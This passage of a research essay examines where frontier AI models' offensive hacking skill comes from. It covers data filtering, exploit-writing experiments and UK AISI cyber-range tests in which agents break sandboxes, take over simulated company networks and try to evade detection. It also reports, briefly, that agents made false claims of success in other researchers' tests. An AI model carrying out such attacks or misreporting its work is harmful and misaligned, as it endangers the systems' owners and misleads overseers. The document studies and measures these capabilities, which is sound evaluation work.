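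The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens reduced this to about one seven-thousandth of the computing power they had actually used, while removing whole documents reduced it to about one-thirtieth. The models with hidden tokens scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger.

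When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. They also point out that a classifier needs the surrounding words to tell whether "virus" refers to a disease or to computer security. A more basic difficulty is that their filter removes text about a subject, while a developer wants to remove whatever makes a model good at it, which may include passages that never mention the subject.

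These experiments show that a model can fail to learn most of a subject if its developer removes the relevant text early and thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any text. Hacking involves both. The exact request that triggers one flaw may appear on a single page, while a model could learn the habit of considering how a program might mishandle its input from thousands of ordinary discussions of bugs.

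### A pretraining experiment with security text

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included computer security among the subjects they removed. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and academic papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Security therefore made up about 0.25% of the training text, close to its estimated share of the web.

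One experiment compared ordinary filtering with a method called GRAM, which gives the network a small extra part for each special subject. When the model trains on a security paper, the security part always learns from it, while the shared part learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later switch off the security part and get a model that behaves much as if it had never trained on the papers. One training run can therefore produce a version with the security part for trusted users and a version without it for everyone else.

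Across the four subjects, switching off part of the model removed about as much as filtering did. This removal also held up better than removal after training when the model was briefly retrained on the subject with about half a million tokens. In models of up to five billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions grew with model size on the removed material and stayed small on the rest, which agrees with the results for medicine.

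The experiment provides only limited evidence about hacking. The security text consisted of academic papers, which rarely contain the commands and output of a walkthrough. The experiment measured how well a model predicted more text of the same kind, so it didn't show whether the filtered model would have been worse at attacks. The general training data also kept its web pages and nearly all of its code. The experiment does show that removing a quarter of one per cent of the text can make a difference, because the remaining text doesn't fully make up for the loss.

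### Why hacking may be harder to remove

A filter aimed at walkthroughs would leave in the internet standards, manuals and repair notes that attackers also learn from. Removing those too would make the model worse at programming. *Deep Ignorance* could discard one document in twelve because the developers of a general model can leave out much of virology. They would find it much harder to leave out pages about memory errors, database queries and network settings.

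The overlap also exists in biology. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared how a model represents harmless virology questions and questions related to biological weapons. They found that 43% of the harmless questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the dangerous ones. When they trained the model simply to refuse the dangerous questions, it also refused 97 of 166 harmless ones. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives low-level system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, as an example of vocabulary that harmless and dangerous work share. Someone repairing a flaw may need to understand exactly the same lines of code as someone exploiting it.

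Some evidence suggests that programming and hacking overlap less than this argument implies. The Cyber-Zero team tested a 32-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to repair software. It solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. The team concluded that debugging skill did not carry over. But narrow training can also make a model worse at other tasks, and a smaller version of this model could barely follow instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had much broader training, and its large improvement in exploiting flaws came mostly without dedicated hacking material, so the case for overlap looks stronger, at least for large models.

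Hacking knowledge removed from a model is also cheap to restore. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone trying to restore dangerous biology knowledge to a filtered model might struggle to find good training text. Their own test material came from a project that cost more than $200,000. For hacking, thousands of walkthroughs are available for free, and Zhuo and colleagues have shown how to turn them into training sessions.

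A model might relearn some hacking through practice, which a biology model can't do with its subject because it can't run its own laboratory experiments. Pentest-R1, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo all started from models with ordinary pretraining, so they can't show how much a model that had never read security text would learn through practice.

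## What models do where no walkthrough exists

No walkthrough can exist for a flaw that no one knows about or a network that no one has attacked, so a model that succeeds against either has to work out at least part of the attack itself. Several teams tested models on such targets in 2026, and the strongest models did well in most of the tests.

### An undisclosed flaw

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes an experiment from January 2026 on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An agent that Heelan had built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a new flaw in the program. Heelan then asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for the flaw in six scenarios. These had different goals, such as opening a command line, writing a file or connecting to an outside server, and Heelan added various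 modern protections and other restrictions.

The two agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. No exploit for the flaw was public, so the agents had to read the source code, debug the program and learn from failed attempts. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

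In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write some text to a file. Heelan had removed every QuickJS function that could reach the file system, a sandbox stopped the agent from opening a command line, and the processor blocked a common way of stringing existing pieces of code together. GPT-5.2 got around these restrictions with a chain of seven function calls. The run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours, and cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents Heelan was running in parallel.

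QuickJS is a fairly easy target. Heelan notes that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex.

### Work that an agent can check for itself

Heelan expects AI to "industrialise" many parts of hacking. An organisation's results would depend on how many tokens it could pay for, rather than how many hackers it employed. The parts that change sooner should be those where an agent has somewhere to search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one.

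Exploit development offers both. For example, QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so in one kind of test, Heelan's checking program counted an exploit as working if a connection arrived, which could only come from a command line the exploit had opened.

An exploit developer can also crash a private copy of a program repeatedly before attacking the real target. An intruder inside a company's network has no such copy, and one mistake may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan therefore thinks the experiment is weaker evidence about breaking in, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data, all of which require some searching on the live system.

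Heelan suggests watching a legal job with the same difficulty, keeping a company's production systems running. There too, an agent could make an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the main database. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this work.

An agent can make up for missing written guidance through trial and error only where it can experiment without being detected. Where its experiments could be detected, it needs to know more before it starts.

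### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because of its skill at writing exploits. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most that the model could turn flaws into small building blocks and combine those blocks into complete attacks.

Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) summarises the company's tests on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and the earlier Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register (one of the processor's small storage slots), a step towards a full exploit.

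The model's system card scores the same kind of test differently. According to hugobowne, in *Firefox 147*, it gives Mythos Preview 84% and Opus 4.6 15.2%. The two accounts agree if each model made 250 attempts and the percentages also count register control:

(181 + 29) ÷ 250 = 84%

On that reading, 38 of Opus 4.6's attempts got at least as far as register control, but only two of them (about 5%) ended in a finished exploit. Mythos Preview got that far in 210 attempts and finished 181 (86%). The older model mostly lacked the ability to finish, which is consistent with an execution gap.

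Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused one crash of lower severity.

Anthropic attributes these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says it did not explicitly train the model in security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar, wider trend, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

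Anthropic's account covers only deliberate training in security. The model's pretraining data could still have included many public exploits, as it probably does for any model trained on ordinary web text and code.

In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a machine-learning researcher who writes as uberdavid suggests that an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning on code produced the skill. The researcher calls this informed speculation, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. *Behold Mythos!* notes that the company has not disclosed the training data or methods for the later Mythos 5 either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of these models' skill came from existing text and how much from practice during training.

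The improvement has continued. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal security tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the security tests in the card, including the Firefox one. Anthropic probably trained Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on much the same public text, so the difference between them likely has another cause, such as size or later training.

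### Flaws too new to have been studied

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 post-2023 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models earn credit for each stage of an exploit, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the difference may come from published solutions that the model had seen, though the newer flaws may also be harder. During the test, Astra found two V8 flaws that it can't have read about, because nobody had reported them, and used them as part of an exploit.

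### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

An exploit is only one part of an attack on a company. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute used to adapt public CTF challenges. It found them too simple and unrealistic, with little monitoring for intruders, so it began to build its own ranges, or simulated networks.

In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI divides the attack into 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models normally get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The range has a deliberate route to the database, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

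The table shows how often models completed AISI's ranges. Cooling Tower is an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a better-protected company network.

| Model | Results published | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
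| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished three attempts in ten would pass each step about 96% of the time (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963) and average only about 18 steps. The same calculation gives 12 steps for Kimi K3, which averaged 17. Both models got further before failing than they would have if the steps were equally hard, so the later steps were probably harder, though ten attempts is a small sample. TechInformed notes that the later steps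 require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. They include taking apart compiled programs and tampering with the system that builds the company's software.

AISI designed Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, to be much harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. A model could not have read the intended solution beforehand, because the designers didn't have one.

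*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's defences as a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines, and separate domains for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a computer with standard attack tools and a network connection, but no account on the company's systems. AISI told it only the goal, which was to take over the Windows systems in the research domain by recovering the stored form of the administrator's password.

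GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access. They therefore had to rely on what they had learned in training, what they found on the network and the tools available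 to them.

A mistake in the router's settings made the range easier than AISI intended, because the models could disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's stronger password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards against misuse, so the public versions would refuse much of this work.

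Most real companies have larger networks than Zero Energy's and use cloud services, which could make an attack easier by giving an intruder more ways in, or harder by giving them more to understand. Zero Energy also had no real users, so the test involved little of the collective knowledge that Collins considered hardest to write down, such as how colleagues at one company normally behave.

### When someone is defending

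Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team, human or automated, that investigated alarms and responded. By Heelan's reasoning, such a team would make the work much harder for a model, because the model could no longer make mistakes freely.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over both test networks when nobody was defending them. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company develops such defences, so it has an interest in the result.

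The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It reported that the average success rate rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. On evading detection, the rate rose only from 51% to 52%. A model gets little useful feedback when an attempt fails because someone noticed it, so Heelan would expect slow progress here. A shortage of public text about evasion could produce the same pattern, since people who evade detection for a living have good reason not to publish their methods.

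Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports that, in tests led by experts, the same model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers may have chosen different targets or given the model different amounts of time and help.

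### The software around the model

A model also needs software that passes it the results of its commands, keeps track of its progress and offers it tools. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, removed nearly all of this for a comparison of 18 models, half American and half Chinese. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the results, which the firm published in September 2026.

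Each model had its own computer and typed one command at a time, with no list of tools and nobody guiding it. Half the score was for finding flaws in compiled programs without seeing their source code, and half was for progress through a defended company network, from first access to full control. Booz Allen judged that progress from network records rather than the models' own reports, which guards against the false claims of success that other researchers have found.

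Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete the intrusion. When Booz Allen gave it a stolen employee password, it took control on every attempt and worked out its own route to higher privileges. It was also the only model to succeed without a password.

Booz Allen then gave the 15th-place model an attack harness (supporting software designed for this kind of work), and the model matched Mythos. The weaker model must already have been able to carry out most of the individual steps, at least with some direction. The harness may have helped it stick to a plan over a long attack, or it may have contained its expert authors' know-how. In the second case, some of the gain came from written advice, as with the hints that Ji and colleagues built into CTFAgent.

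The firm upgraded only one model, so the result doesn't show that a harness would lift every weak model to the top. Still, the result makes the ranking a poor guide to what each model knows about hacking.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in a later Booz Allen test on industrial equipment, models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. They reached the industrial controls from a foothold at the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes, and they also moved physical equipment. Slayton argued in 2017 that knowledge of particular industrial systems was the main expense of an attack like Stuxnet. If models can work out unfamiliar equipment this quickly, that expense may fall somewhat, though a laboratory is far simpler than a uranium enrichment plant.

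### Why Kimi K3 fell short

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests, including coding, but much less well at hacking. When the British and American institutes tested it jointly in July 2026, it scored 32% on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did not reach code execution, the last and most serious stage, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models reached it on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain the gap.

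If public text alone taught some models to reach code execution, Moonshot could have collected that text for Kimi K3 as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI could for their models. Moonshot may have collected less of it or filtered more out. The American companies may also have private material, such as work they commissioned from security experts, but neither side has published enough for outsiders to check.

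The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation. Michael Kratsios, an American official, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on them could catch up in coding but still lag in hacking.

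The mechanism is plausible because, as the security company FireCompass notes, Fable 5 passes hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. But the accusation is unproven, and the same weakness could arise without copying. Moonshot may have given the model too little practice on long tasks like exploit development, which models seldom complete from reading alone.

Kimi K3 may also have simply been a few months behind the leading American models. FireCompass reproduces ExploitBench scores from Anthropic's own comparison, which gives GPT-5.5 34%, Opus 4.8 40% and Mythos 5 78%. The institutes' average for the leading American models was 76.2%, so the two sets of scores seem roughly comparable. On that basis Kimi K3, at 32%, was close to GPT-5.5, which AISI had already tested by May. GPT-5.5's score can be explained without distillation, so Kimi K3's may not need that explanation either.

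Results on other tests can overstate how well a model develops exploits. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest CTF tasks, but the research group Epoch AI considers the April version of Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Many of the tests people first used to compare the two were too easy to reveal the difference. Kimi K3 may also have looked closer to the leading models than it was, because the tests it had done well on were easier than ExploitBench.

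Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly despite the removal of hacking material, which suggests that Kimi K3 lacked practice more than specialist text. Distillation may still have contributed to the gap, because extra practice could also fix a weakness caused by distillation.

### Known techniques on new targets

Known techniques can work on a new target. Heelan points out that the QuickJS exploits used known weaknesses in the protections, the same ones that human exploit developers rely on. The exploits combined these weaknesses in new ways, but none broke a protection in a generally new way.

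If a hacker knows 20 published techniques and an attack uses five of them in a particular order, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible sequences. Almost none would work on a given target, but the ones that did would probably be missing from public text, even if every technique in them had its own walkthrough. A model could therefore carry out an attack that nobody had described, using only techniques it had learned from public text.

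GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest QuickJS scenario is a less clear case. Heelan hadn't seen the approach before and couldn't find it written down online, but wouldn't be surprised if CTF players and professional developers already used it without having published it. If they do, the model rediscovered an unpublished technique by trial and error, for about $150. Even so, it had presumably learned from text how programs use memory and how the protections worked.

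Zero Energy goes further, because AISI describes the models' work as "original and experimental security research" and Zorz reports that they devised new techniques. Their research drew on network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Public standards and manuals cover all three at length, and a human researcher would have learned them there too. GPT-5.6 Sol had probably read much of the same material and still failed every attempt, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Reading was evidently not enough for Sol under those conditions, but the Astra models may still have needed it.

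Every model in these tests had been trained on text about hacking. The tests show that a model can solve a problem without a published solution to it, but not that it could do so without training on other text about hacking.

Most attackers have little need for original research. According to the NCSC, the AI-assisted attacks it had seen since September mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).
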